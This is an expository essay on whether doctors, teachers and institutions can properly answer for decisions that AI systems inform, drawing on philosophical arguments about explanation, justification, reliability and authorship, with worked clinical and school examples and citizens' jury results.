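# Human Responsibility for Reasons in AI-Informed Health and Education Decisions

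## What it means for a person to answer for a decision an AI system informed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now inform many decisions in health care and education. Hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, mark suspicious regions on a scan and rank treatments. Schools and universities use them to score essays and to warn staff that a student may fail or drop out. In most of these settings, a person or an institution still makes the decision. The doctor prescribes, the insurer pays or refuses, and the teacher enters the grade. The patient or student can ask why, and whoever made the decision owes them an answer.

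Many of these systems supply reasons along with their advice, so a doctor who once had to work out her own grounds for a treatment can now read reasons on a screen. She may still be unable to defend the treatment on those grounds if the patient presses her.

### Justificatory agency

Justificatory agency is the ability of a person or institution to state the reasons for their decision, support them with evidence, answer objections and revise the decision when the reasons fail. It is a descriptive label, not a standard term in the literature. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, used a similar phrase for something researchers should build into AI systems, whereas justificatory agency belongs to the person or institution making the decision.

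The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, which grew out of his 2001 inaugural lecture at Oxford, defined responsibility in its basic sense as the ability to offer justifications and excuses for what one did. He added that the person must explain the action without inventing reasons that played no part in it. This condition matters a good deal when software can write reasons on request.

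The four abilities are easiest to see in a case without AI. Suppose a lecturer fails a student's essay, partly because a source is missing. She can state her reasons if she can tell the student why the essay lost marks, and she can support them if she can point to the passages and the marking scheme. If the student objects that the source is in a footnote, she must be able to tell whether that matters and, if it does, change the mark. A person or office may have some of these abilities without the others. A teaching assistant may be able to explain a mark fully but have no power to change it, while an appeals office may be able to change it without ever reading the essay. An institution may therefore have justificatory agency that no single employee has, or lack it even though each employee did part of the job well.

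Jing (2026), writing about humanities scholarship in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, gives nearly the same list. He worries that a generated text may win recognition when no one remains who can state reasons for it, answer objections, or revise or withdraw it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, also considers who receives the answer. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A patient, an appeal panel or a court can be such a forum.

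Answerability, a separate notion, means being the one who can properly be asked for the reasons and who owes a reply. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, describes it as being open, in principle, to demands for justification. A doctor is answerable for a prescription but not for her height, because it makes no sense to demand that she justify how tall she is. Someone can be answerable without having justificatory agency, because answerability is a position and justificatory agency is an ability. In an example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a research-group leader lets an AI assistant decline meetings on her behalf, and the pattern of refusals slowly cuts a student off from supervision. The leader still owes the student an answer, even if she cannot reconstruct which factors led the assistant to decline the meetings.

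Owing an answer is also different from deserving blame. The group leader may be able to justify the refusals by showing that nothing was wrong with them. Or she may excuse herself by conceding the fault but showing that she could not reasonably have known of it. She may deserve blame only if both replies fail.

### Explanations, justifications and two kinds of reason

An explanation is an account of how or why an output or decision came about, while a justification is an account of why a decision was right or permissible, given the evidence and applicable standards. Medicine has long had justifications without explanations. As *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) points out, doctors prescribed aspirin and statins without understanding how they worked, and clinical trials justified the practice. A decision can also be easy to explain but impossible to justify. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026),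 in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple and fully transparent program for allocating donor organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

Writers on AI do not consistently distinguish justification from explanation. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, found that some treat justification as a synonym for explanation, some treat it as a subtype, and others separate the two. A claim that a system "justifies its output" may therefore mean only that it displays some account of how the output arose.

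A similar distinction applies to reasons, which can be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to decide. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers start from this distinction. Babic and his co-authors illustrate it with John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. His wish to find out is his motivating reason and explains why he went. The risk to whoever receives the blood is a normative reason against going, and he could have asked his own doctor for a test.

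The same consideration can both explain and justify a decision, and a good answer normally includes considerations that do both. A teacher who admits that he marked an essay down out of irritation has explained the mark honestly but has not justified it. If he later finds a sound objection to the essay and presents it as his reason for the mark, he may have a justification, but he has given a false account of his decision. Gardner's condition rules out this second reply. An appeal court is more lenient, as Babic and colleagues observe, because it ordinarily reviews the quality of the reasons the trial judge gave and does not examine the judge's private motives.

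It is less obvious that software has motivating reasons at all. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) apply the term in a loose, functional sense to information that plays a certain role in determining an AI system's output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. Philosophers disagree over whether a professional must have access to such reasons before she can answer for a decision.

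### How AI systems supply reasons

Perhaps the most common form of explanation in risk prediction is a score with feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. For example, a student's risk score might appear beside a list that gives attendance a large share and homework a small one. Feature attributions are a kind of post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output. Because the shares apply only to the score, they do not show that poor attendance is causing the student's difficulties or that better attendance would solve them.

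For medical images, the reason is often a highlighted region. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, a prototype for physicians who are not radiologists. It marks areas of a chest X-ray, labels each as normal, abnormal or relevant to the physician's question, and displays contrasting images. The highlight shows the physician where to look, but a diagnosis also depends on the patient's history and other examinations. Physicians often want that information more than an account of how the software processed the image.

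A system may also cite a guideline, a study or a school rule. Grounding is the degree to which each claim in a rationale can be traced to a record, source or rule, and it is useful because a reader can check the source. But a well-grounded rationale can still support a poor judgement. Jing describes a historical report in which every citation is genuine, but the central causal claim merely repeats another scholar's view and does not address the contrary evidence. A treatment recommendation can fail in the same way if it accurately quotes a guideline written for a different kind of patient.

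Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, can also give reasons in conversation. A user who asks why receives several well-made paragraphs, and can ask again for more. Some models also produce a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The important property of both is faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons match what actually produced the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that a plausible rationale is not by itself evidence of faithfulness. People have the same weakness, since they can give convincing reasons for a choice they did not make when an experimenter has secretly switched the outcome.

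The last form is a draft. Software called an AI scribe prepares the clinical note, and other tools write letters, patient summaries or feedback on student work. Unlike a score or a highlight, a draft is already in the professional's voice. Once she signs it, the reasons in it are recorded as hers, whether or not she considered them. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, a 2026 framework for therapists, holds that the clinician keeps professional responsibility for decisions and should disclose material use of such tools. A signed draft is not necessarily a decision record, which is a written account of a decision, the evidence used, the AI system's part in it and the decider's own reasons. Many clinical notes would include the evidence but not mention the AI system.

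These forms often appear together. The clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) could see risk predictions, recommended plans and other clinicians' actions while deciding on treatment. Colleagues' actions may well reassure a doctor who was already inclined the same way, but they are not a reason about the patient.

### The doctor and treatment Y

Suppose a doctor favours treatment X because the patient did well on a similar drug and wants to avoid hospital visits. These reasons are good but not conclusive. An AI system recommends treatment Y, with a fluent rationale that mentions the patient's kidney function and cites a guideline.

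Baum and colleagues analyse a disagreement with this structure in hiring. A manager, Herbert, ranks an applicant named April among his top three, but an accredited system leaves her off its shortlist without explanation. The system may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case Herbert's reasons for hiring her would become a reason not to. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes settle whose judgement to trust, but often the two records are equally good or nobody can measure them.

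The doctor is better off than Herbert, because she has a rationale to examine. She can look up the kidney results and read the guideline. If the points hold and bear on this patient, she may adopt them as her own reasons, and for that purpose it matters little what went on inside the software. But if the kidney result turns out to be out of date, she cannot conclude that the recommendation is unsupported, since the system may have ranked Y first on other grounds. The rationale gives her claims to test, but unless it is faithful, it does not show what the recommendation depends on. She could at least ask a human colleague what their advice depended on. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, notes that doctors who disagree learn to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots, but that it is unclear how much weight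 to give an algorithm's contrary advice.

The patient may also object for a reason that isn't in any medical record. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024), an AI system advises against chemotherapy because it would add six months of life but moderately reduce quality of life. The patient, Alice, accepts the discomfort because she wants to live long enough to attend her granddaughter's birth in six months. The system's reason therefore doesn't hold for her, although its medical facts are all correct. Treatment rankings generally contain this kind of value judgement. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by length of life and not by quality of life.

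If the doctor now prescribes Y, the case adds to her adherence, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the AI system's advice. Adherence does not distinguish a doctor who checked the rationale from one who gave way to it. Giving way would be automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing contrary evidence. The difference shows when the patient asks why the plan changed. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) holds that informed consent has to include the reasons underlying the physician's recommendation, and "the system preferred Y" at best tells the patient where the recommendation came from. If the doctor stays with X, she may also have to tell the patient why she set the advice aside.

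### The teacher and the early-warning flag

An early-warning system notifies a physics teacher that one of his students will fail the final exam. The system searches records of past students for patterns that precede failure. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, discuss a hypothetical system of this kind, tested on 1,000 students whose data was not used to train it.

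| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system was right about 30 + 900 students, so its accuracy is 930/1,000, or 93%. That figure is nearly useless to the teacher, because only 50 students failed, and a rule that predicted a pass for everybody would have reached 95% without identifying any of them.

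The system's precision and sensitivity matter more. Of the 80 students it flagged, 30 failed, so its precision is 37.5%. It caught 30 of the 50 students who failed, so its sensitivity is 60%. Kieser and colleagues call this only slightly better than a coin toss, which somewhat understates the system's performance. A coin would flag about 500 students to catch half of the failures, and only 5% of those flagged would fail. The system's flag is informative because flagged students failed at seven and a half times the average rate, although most of them passed.

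The 37.5% is an average over the 80 flagged students, so an individual student's risk may differ from it, and a system is rarely equally confident about all of them. Suppose that 20 of the flagged students each had a 75% chance of failing and the other 60 each had a 25% chance. The expected number of failures would still be 30, as in the table, with 15 from each group, but a teacher would need to have quite different conversations with the two groups. Kieser and colleagues therefore want systems to report the uncertainty of each prediction. They also caution that cohorts change, so a rate measured on earlier students may not hold for this year's class.

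The student's mother asks for a meeting. The teacher can truthfully tell her that a program flagged her daughter, that about three in eight flagged students failed in testing, and that this is well above the overall rate of one in twenty. He can add what he has seen himself, such as that her daughter left the last two problem sets unfinished. He cannot tell her that her daughter will fail, even though the notice was worded that way, or that the warning is 93% certain, or that her daughter's personal risk is 37.5%. If the notice lists low quiz scores as the main factor, he may say that the program gave them the most weight, if that attribution is accurate, but not that they are causing her daughter's trouble. He also should not tell the parent of an unflagged student that all is well, because about 2.2% of the students predicted to pass, 20 in all, went on to fail.

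The teacher can't tell from these numbers alone what he should do. An hour of extra help each week is easy to justify at three in eight, because a student who would have passed anyway loses little. Compulsory summer school is harder to justify on the same flag. The teacher can answer for that choice, but he probably did not choose the system or the threshold at which it flags a student. A lower threshold would generally flag more of the students who are going to fail, but also more of those who would pass. The school must answer to the parents for where it set the threshold.

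Suppose the mother replies that her daughter missed the two problem sets because she was in hospital. The teacher can check this. If it is true, he no longer has his own evidence that the warning fits this student, and he should be able to change the plan, even though the system still shows the flag and the flag's precision is still 37.5%.

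## Arguments over whether professionals must be able to give reasons

If the physics teacher had relied on the flag alone, he could have told the mother only how often such flags are right. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether that would be enough. Most of their arguments concern medicine, and some apply poorly to teaching.

### What reasons do for the people involved

Courts and public agencies have long had to give reasons for their decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of this practice: to make decisions better and more just, to allow people to challenge them, to respect the people on both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

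Reasons help the person affected contest a decision. Someone who knows why an agency refused her can respond to those grounds and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. Reasons also matter when no appeal is possible. A supreme court still explains its ruling to the losing side, and so treats the loser as someone who can follow and criticize an argument.

A requirement to give reasons can also change a decision before anybody asks about it, because a person who expects to write down her reasons tends to work more slowly and to prefer a decision she can defend. Her stated reasons guide other people and commit her to treating similar cases alike, which makes her decisions easier to accept.

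Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors argue that when software makes a decision and explains it, the explanation serves only the last purpose, authority. Having to explain a decision does not make a program decide more carefully, so the explanation may win acceptance for the decision without improving it. It does press a doctor or teacher who is making the decision to take more care, but only if she has to produce the reasons herself. If she forwards a paragraph that the software wrote, the patient receives reasons that nobody had to think through. Babic and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an institution can use justifications merely to placate people, and they do not consider this a good reason to demand them.

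It is less clear that a patient's consent requires an explanation of the software. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. They point out that doctors already obtain consent to treat illnesses whose cause is unknown or which they diagnosed only by ruling out alternatives. A doctor who uses an AI system alongside other knowledge can explain her own thinking to the patient. They argue that if she has nothing else to go on, an explanation from the system doesn't help, because she could not assess it. This last claim is too strong, because the doctor considering treatment Y may have no view about which drug is better and still be able to see that the kidney result is out of date.

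### Whether reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy first in 2019. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments that work in trials, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Researchers can test an opaque AI system in a similar way.
3. Choosing a less accurate system or person over a more accurate one exposes patients to avoidable illness and death.
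4. So doctors may rely on a well-tested AI system without being able to explain its outputs.

The first premise is hard to deny, given the history of aspirin and statins. The second is weaker, because a drug that works in a trial will usually work in the next hospital, but an AI system may not. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model that, during its development, beat expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease. In a Thai hospital, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this was a fault in that particular model, and that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data. She can do this for age or ethnicity, but she wouldn't think to compare the lighting unless she already knew it mattered.

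Average accuracy can also hide errors about particular groups. In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had done better only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. London answers that a model with fuller data on treatment would have learned how dangerous the combination is. He may be right, but doctors have to use the model they are given, and they could not have detected this error from its overall accuracy. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective factor would probably have been suspicious at once.

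Computational reliabilism, a more developed version of the view, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. It holds that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. Evidence of reliability includes the system's accuracy, whether it uses relevant data and sound concepts, and whether people outside the project can audit and correct it.

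Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend this definition to a person working with an AI system. A patient or student is justified in believing what the pair concludes if and only if their way of working together is reliable. One sign of this is complementarity, which means that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone:

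error of the pair < min(error of the person, error of the AI system)

If a doctor is wrong in 15% of cases and the system in 10%, complementarity requires the pair to be wrong in fewer than 10%. The condition is relative, so a pair that is wrong 48% of the time would meet it if each alone was wrong half the time. Ferrario and his co-authors therefore treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, not proof. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people with AI assistance often outperformed people working alone, but on average did not outperform the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

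Reliabilism gives a patient a way to decide when to believe a prediction, but even a perfect record of predictions would not settle whether she should accept a treatment. Alice, who wanted to live long enough to attend her granddaughter's birth, could believe everything the system predicted and still have a good reason to reject its advice.

### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that decisions need reasons but deny that these must describe how the software worked. Their argument has four premises:

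1. A good explanation gives the reasons that actually moved the decider.
2. Post hoc methods cannot recover such reasons from an opaque AI system.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing what moved the decider.
4. What matters most to people affected by a decision is whether it can be justified.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

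To support the second premise, they describe LIME, a feature-attribution method. When a bank refuses Steve a loan based on an opaque model's output, LIME builds a simple linear model that produces the same output in his case. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. But these weights may not explain the result for the next applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve near one point without matching it elsewhere. Technical tests can partly settle how well such methods work.

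The third premise rests on the analogy with appeal courts, which review a trial judge's stated reasons and not his motives. A US federal appellate judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact, defers to the trial judge's view of witnesses, and looks for legal errors. She does so even if she privately suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, though evidence of a bribe would be an exception. Babic and his co-authors add that several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and that the trial judge may not know which considerations actually led him to his decision.

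The analogy has a limit, which they partly concede. An appeal reviews a justification that somebody has already given. The trial judge had to write an opinion, knowing that a higher court might read it. An opaque AI system produces only a score, so somebody still has to supply the justification.

In their main example, an automated system places Tom low in the queue for a donated kidney, and he demands to know why. A list of feature weights would not tell him whether his place is fair. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients. It would also stay within limits that apply whatever the consequences, such as a ban on considering a patient's race.

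Babic and his co-authors then imagine a queue that would be very hard to justify. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The hospital might still defend the result if it had assigned the places at random. Babic and his co-authors think a lottery could be fair for scarce vaccines in an emergency, though ordinarily not for kidneys. They leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcome or both.

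But a defence based on the process requires knowing what the process was. A random draw would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts, so Tom would have good reason to doubt that the order was random. In another of their examples, a clinic treats the sickest flu patients first and turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as White patients. This may be defensible if the White patients were sicker, but much less so if the clinic's test missed illness in Black patients. Here too, the clinic has to find out which is true before it can justify its decisions. Babic and his co-authors are right that Tom doesn't need a description of the software's inner workings, but he may well need some account of how his place was decided.

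They also doubt that software should write the justifications. Data about patients cannot settle which moral principle should take priority, and neither can a survey of what most people prefer, because majorities have approved of grave wrongs such as slavery. They call this a first view and do not claim to have proved it.

Muralidharan and colleagues are more hopeful about automation, though Savulescu is an author of both works. They also think that patients are owed a justification. They consider it unsatisfactory to tell a patient that she cannot have chemotherapy because of the output of an algorithm that is rarely wrong. They propose pairing an opaque system with a second program that looks for a medical justification of each output. Similar software for identifying birds can justify labelling a picture as a western grebe by citing the bird's long white neck, yellow beak and red eyes.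 If the second program can find only a poor justification, the doctor has some evidence that the first has made a mistake.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, see a danger in this. They compare such a program to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because he can make a persuasive case for anything, the patient learns nothing from the fact that his case is persuasive.

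The disagreement depends on whether the second program writes convincing rationales more often for right recommendations than for wrong ones. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and that the program writes a convincing rationale for 95% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. A recommendation with a convincing rationale is then still 90% likely to be right. If the program instead writes convincing rationales for 90% of the right recommendations and only 30% of the wrong ones, 810 of the 840 recommendations with convincing rationales are right, or about 96%. An unconvincing rationale lowers the chance to about 56%, since 90 of the other 160 recommendations are right. A doctor who rejected all 160 would therefore be wrong about most of them, at least if she had no other evidence and only two treatments to choose from.

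### Learning from the system's reasons

Lim and colleagues think that doctors benefit from knowing why a system made its recommendation. They call a system transparent if a practitioner can feasibly learn the relevant facts about how it reached an output. A post hoc explanation qualifies only if it closely matches the original system. They argue from three premises:

1. People improve their judgements by examining the reasons for a contrary view.
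2. A transparent AI system gives doctors such reasons.
3. Doctors with better judgement treat patients better.

They conclude from these that hospitals have some reason to prefer transparent systems. They do not claim that this reason outweighs every gain in accuracy, and they limit the argument to medicine.

Their central case resembles the choice between treatments X and Y. A doctor favours X, but a transparent system recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that the patient's ethnic group is prone to a certain genetic condition, and changes her mind. She makes a better decision and learns something she can use with later patients.

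If the system is opaque, she has a dilemma. If she stays with X, she is probably choosing the worse treatment, because the system is more accurate than she is. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which Lim and his co-authors regard as a loss of integrity. She may also be tempted to invent a reason for Y, deceiving both herself and the patient.

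Their worry about invented reasons also applies to one of their own replies. In an example they take from Muralidharan and co-authors, a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and gives weight to the seemingly irrelevant fact that he plays badminton. Lim and his co-authors suggest that badminton may stand in for an active lifestyle, which Hal's doctor could then discuss with him. The conversation might be useful, but the doctor would be guessing to fill a gap in the system's reasoning, as she might with an opaque system.

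Still, an unexpected association can be a good starting point for research. Lim and his co-authors mention a system that linked levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to outcomes among cardiac arrest patients on a form of life support. Researchers then developed a new score that included creatinine. Lim and his co-authors accept that this kind of study takes time, which a doctor in an emergency may not have.

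### Control over a system and authorship of a decision

A doctor may examine a system's reasons carefully without asking what the system is for. In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that this can leave a decision with no real author, even when a person has full control over it. Walton founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

In Walton's example, a recruiter reviews a shortlist from software that predicts which applicants will be "high performers". She can override it, and the firm can name her as the person who approved each choice. But neither she nor anyone else at the firm has considered what should count as high performance in this job. They took over a definition that came with the software. The argument is short:

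1. To answer properly for a decision, someone must have judged the aims and standards on which it depends.
2. A person can have the power to override a system although nobody has made that judgement.
3. So control over a system does not guarantee that anyone can properly answer for the decision.

Supporters of "meaningful human control", a standard that began in debates over autonomous weapons, may object that their standard already covers this case. It requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and a system that uses a biased definition of performance would not meet that requirement. Walton replies that somebody must still decide which reasons are relevant.

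Authorship in this sense requires judgement at five points: the system's aims, the standards for a good output, the checks on each output, the decision to act on it, and the final form for which someone will answer. A physician who uses software to draft a clinical note can exercise judgement at all five. Her profession set the aims and standards, and she adopted them when she joined it. She compares the draft with what happened during the appointment, corrects it and signs it. If she signed without reading, she would fail to check the output, however good the draft was. Walton warns that signing without reading becomes more tempting as systems improve, because each correct draft makes the next check seem less necessary.

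The distinction applies easily to schools. A teacher may be free to ignore a flag from an early-warning system while nobody at the school has asked whether failing the final exam is the right outcome to predict, or whether the vendor's threshold suits the school's students. If something goes wrong, the parents will probably blame the teacher. Walton expects blame to fall in this way on junior staff, who had the least say over the system.

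It is hard to tell adopting a standard from merely inheriting it. Walton says that the physician adopted her profession's standards, whereas the recruiter's firm only bought a definition of "high performer". But many physicians have never thought about most of the standards they follow, and the recruiter might defend the definition quite well if challenged. Walton holds that being ready to defend it is not enough, because someone must have chosen it. This requires more than justificatory agency, which is an ability. A recruiter who can defend the definition, hear an objection and get it changed has that ability, even if she had not thought about the definition until an applicant complained.

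### Public reasons and scarce resources

Patient choice cannot settle who gets a scarce kidney or intensive-care bed. Muralidharan and colleagues consider letting patients choose between a treatment the doctor can justify and one recommended by a more reliable but opaque system. They note that this makes no sense when a hospital must choose which of two patients to treat. The patient who is not treated has not consented to the decision.

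The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues on political grounds that people have a right to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and that citizens must be able to examine and assess those reasons in public. Because opaque systems do not supply such reasons, Maclure concludes that the law should require organizations to be able to explain and justify their algorithms' decisions.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the argument can mean two things. It may require people to know how the software reached its result, which raises the same problems as other demands for explanation, including the possible loss of accuracy. Or it may require public reasons for allowing the software to be used. Regulators can give these without knowing how the software works internally, by citing clinical trials and reviews of safety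 and effectiveness. Da Silva would strengthen these regulatory institutions instead of banning opaque systems, and takes the same view of rationing.

This reply supports the hospital's choice of system better than it answers the patient's complaint. A regulator's approval may show that it was reasonable to use the software to rank patients, but Tom wants to know why he is 57th. If his place depends on an old blood test, he can ask for a new one, provided someone tells him the test mattered. According to one of the articles that Blackman and Veerapen review, accuracy matters chiefly to the outcome, while a fair procedure for sharing scarce treatment needs published grounds and a way to revise decisions. They answer that a person who makes the final allocation can provide both. That is true only if the person has her own grounds for the ranking and the power to change it.

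### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

A serious objection to any demand for human reasons is that, if a system is right more often than a doctor, requiring her to act only on reasons she can defend may harm patients. The size of the harm depends on what happens when the doctor and the system disagree. Suppose 1,000 patients each have two possible treatments, one of which is better.

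| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| System wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A doctor who always follows her own judgement chooses the better treatment for 850 patients, and one who always defers to the system does so for 900. The doctor and the system disagree about 150 patients, and the system is right about 100 of them. If examining the reasons lets the doctor settle 120 of these disagreements correctly, 920 patients get the better treatment. If she settles only 90 correctly, the total is 890, ten fewer than if she had always deferred. To do better than deferring, she must be right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements.

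So settling the objection takes experiments as well as argument, because it depends on whether reasons help professionals recognize the system's mistakes. Blackman and Veerapen try to show that requiring explainable systems can never raise the best achievable accuracy. Explainable systems are a subset of all possible systems, and the best of a subset can't be better than the best of the whole set. This is correct, but the best explainable system may be just as accurate as the best system overall. Their argument also concerns the best system that anyone could build, whereas a hospital chooses among a few that exist.

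The objection also overlooks that the system's record gives a doctor a reason to follow a recommendation she cannot explain. She could tell her patient that she would have chosen X, that the system recommends Y, and that in good studies of similar patients the system was right more often than doctors. This is an honest justification, and Lim and colleagues allow that "the AI model said so" may sometimes be an adequate account of a decision. To defend this justification, she would need to know who was in those studies and what the system counted as a better result.

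Another reply, from Muralidharan and his co-authors, is that medical understanding makes a doctor's reliability robust. A doctor who understands why a drug suits her patient can adapt when the patient reacts unexpectedly, whereas a record of past accuracy may not cover the new situation. They treat robustness as something to weigh against accuracy. Robustness may not count for much in a stable setting where the system has a long record.

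### Human reasons as rationalizations

Defenders of opaque systems often add that people are opaque too. A doctor may choose a drug out of habit and then cite a guideline, without realizing that the guideline had little to do with the choice. If patients accept such reasons from doctors, it seems unfair to demand better ones from software. This also poses a problem for Gardner's condition that people must not invent reasons that played no part in what they did, since people may be unable to tell which reasons played a part.

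According to Da Silva, Maclure answers that institutions make up for the weaknesses of individual reasoning. Courts and review bodies ask for reasons in public and correct bad ones. They can do this without knowing a judge's real motives. If a teacher says he took ten marks off an essay for a missing source, a colleague can check whether he did the same to other essays that lacked one. If he didn't, the missing source doesn't explain his marking, even if he sincerely believes it does.

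Review bodies could run the same check on software, so the comparison weakens the idea that opacity is a special defect of machines. But it does not show that human reasons are worthless. People who know in advance that they must give reasons may decide differently, and a person who finds that she has no good answer can change her mind. Both effects depend on her forming the reasons before the decision is settled. If she accepts the system's recommendation and then asks a chatbot to write up the grounds, she is still justifying a decision after the fact, as people do without software, but with a tool that does it much more fluently.

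### Reasons for a grade

In medicine, reasons are valuable mostly because they lead to better treatment or respect the patient's choices, but in education giving reasons is also part of the teacher's job. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued in *The Language of Education* (1960) that to teach is, at least at some points, to submit to the pupil's independent judgement and demand for reasons. Someone who merely gets pupils to hold correct beliefs has not, in this sense, taught them. Royce Sadler argued more practically, in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), that students can improve only if they come to share roughly the teacher's idea of good work, compare their own work with it and act to close the gap. Students who receive only a grade learn that there is a gap but not what it consists of.

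If this is right, the argument from reliability carries over poorly to everyday marking. Paracetamol relieves a patient's headache whether or not she understands how it works, but a comment on an essay doesn't help a student who cannot follow it. Accuracy is also harder to establish in marking. A doctor can often find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, whereas an essay score can usually be checked only against the scores human markers gave, and those are only as good as the markers' reasons.

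Early-warning flags are closer to the medical cases, because students eventually pass or fail. High-stakes exams, whose main purpose is to rank candidates fairly rather than teach them, are also closer to the medical cases. A candidate who narrowly misses a university place is in a similar position to Tom, and needs to know which standard the examiners applied and how to challenge a mistake.

The view that justification matters and explanation does not works for some purposes in essay marking but not for others. On appeal, a second examiner can justify a mark from the essay without knowing why the first examiner gave it. A sound comment can also teach a student something even if it had no influence on the mark. But students use comments to decide what to change. Suppose that software scores an essay mainly on length and vocabulary, then generates a sensible comment about weak evidence. The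 student improves the evidence in her next essay and gets the same score. Although the comment was good advice about writing, it misled her about what the score depended on.

A teacher who uses such software must be able to discuss the feedback with the student, even if he did not write every word of it. He therefore has to know the essay well enough to tell when her objection is a good one. Lim and his co-authors' argument about learning from a system may also apply to him, since a comment he had not thought of could improve his own marking. For a teacher, though, deferring to a score he cannot explain has a further drawback, because even if the score is right, he has no reasoning of his own to show the student.

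## What patients, students and mock jurors say they want explained

Patients may care less about reasons than the philosophers who argue on their behalf do. Researchers have asked the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, whether they want to know that a doctor used AI, and whether a doctor who overrode an AI system should be liable for the harm that followed. The answers vary a lot with the decision and with how the researchers asked the question.

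### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a small group, roughly representative of the population, that hears expert witnesses, discusses a policy question and votes. Each of these juries had 18 members, who received £500 for five days. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate.

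The jurors discussed four uses of fully automated systems: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and predicting reoffending. For each use, they chose among three systems. People could always trace system A's reasoning from start to finish. System B showed them which variables mattered but not how. System C gave no explanation.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
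|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below human experts | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | Equal to human experts | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | Above human experts | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In each of the two medical cases, at least 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. In the other two, most jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation. They reasoned that an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, while there may be no single best person for a job. They also worried more about biased data in nonmedical cases.

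The jurors did see some value in explanations in medicine. In the kidney case, 13 of them said it was very or fairly important for an individual to receive one. Only three jurors voted against system C, which would explain almost nothing, so at least ten of those 13 must have chosen it, putting a successful transplant ahead of an explanation.

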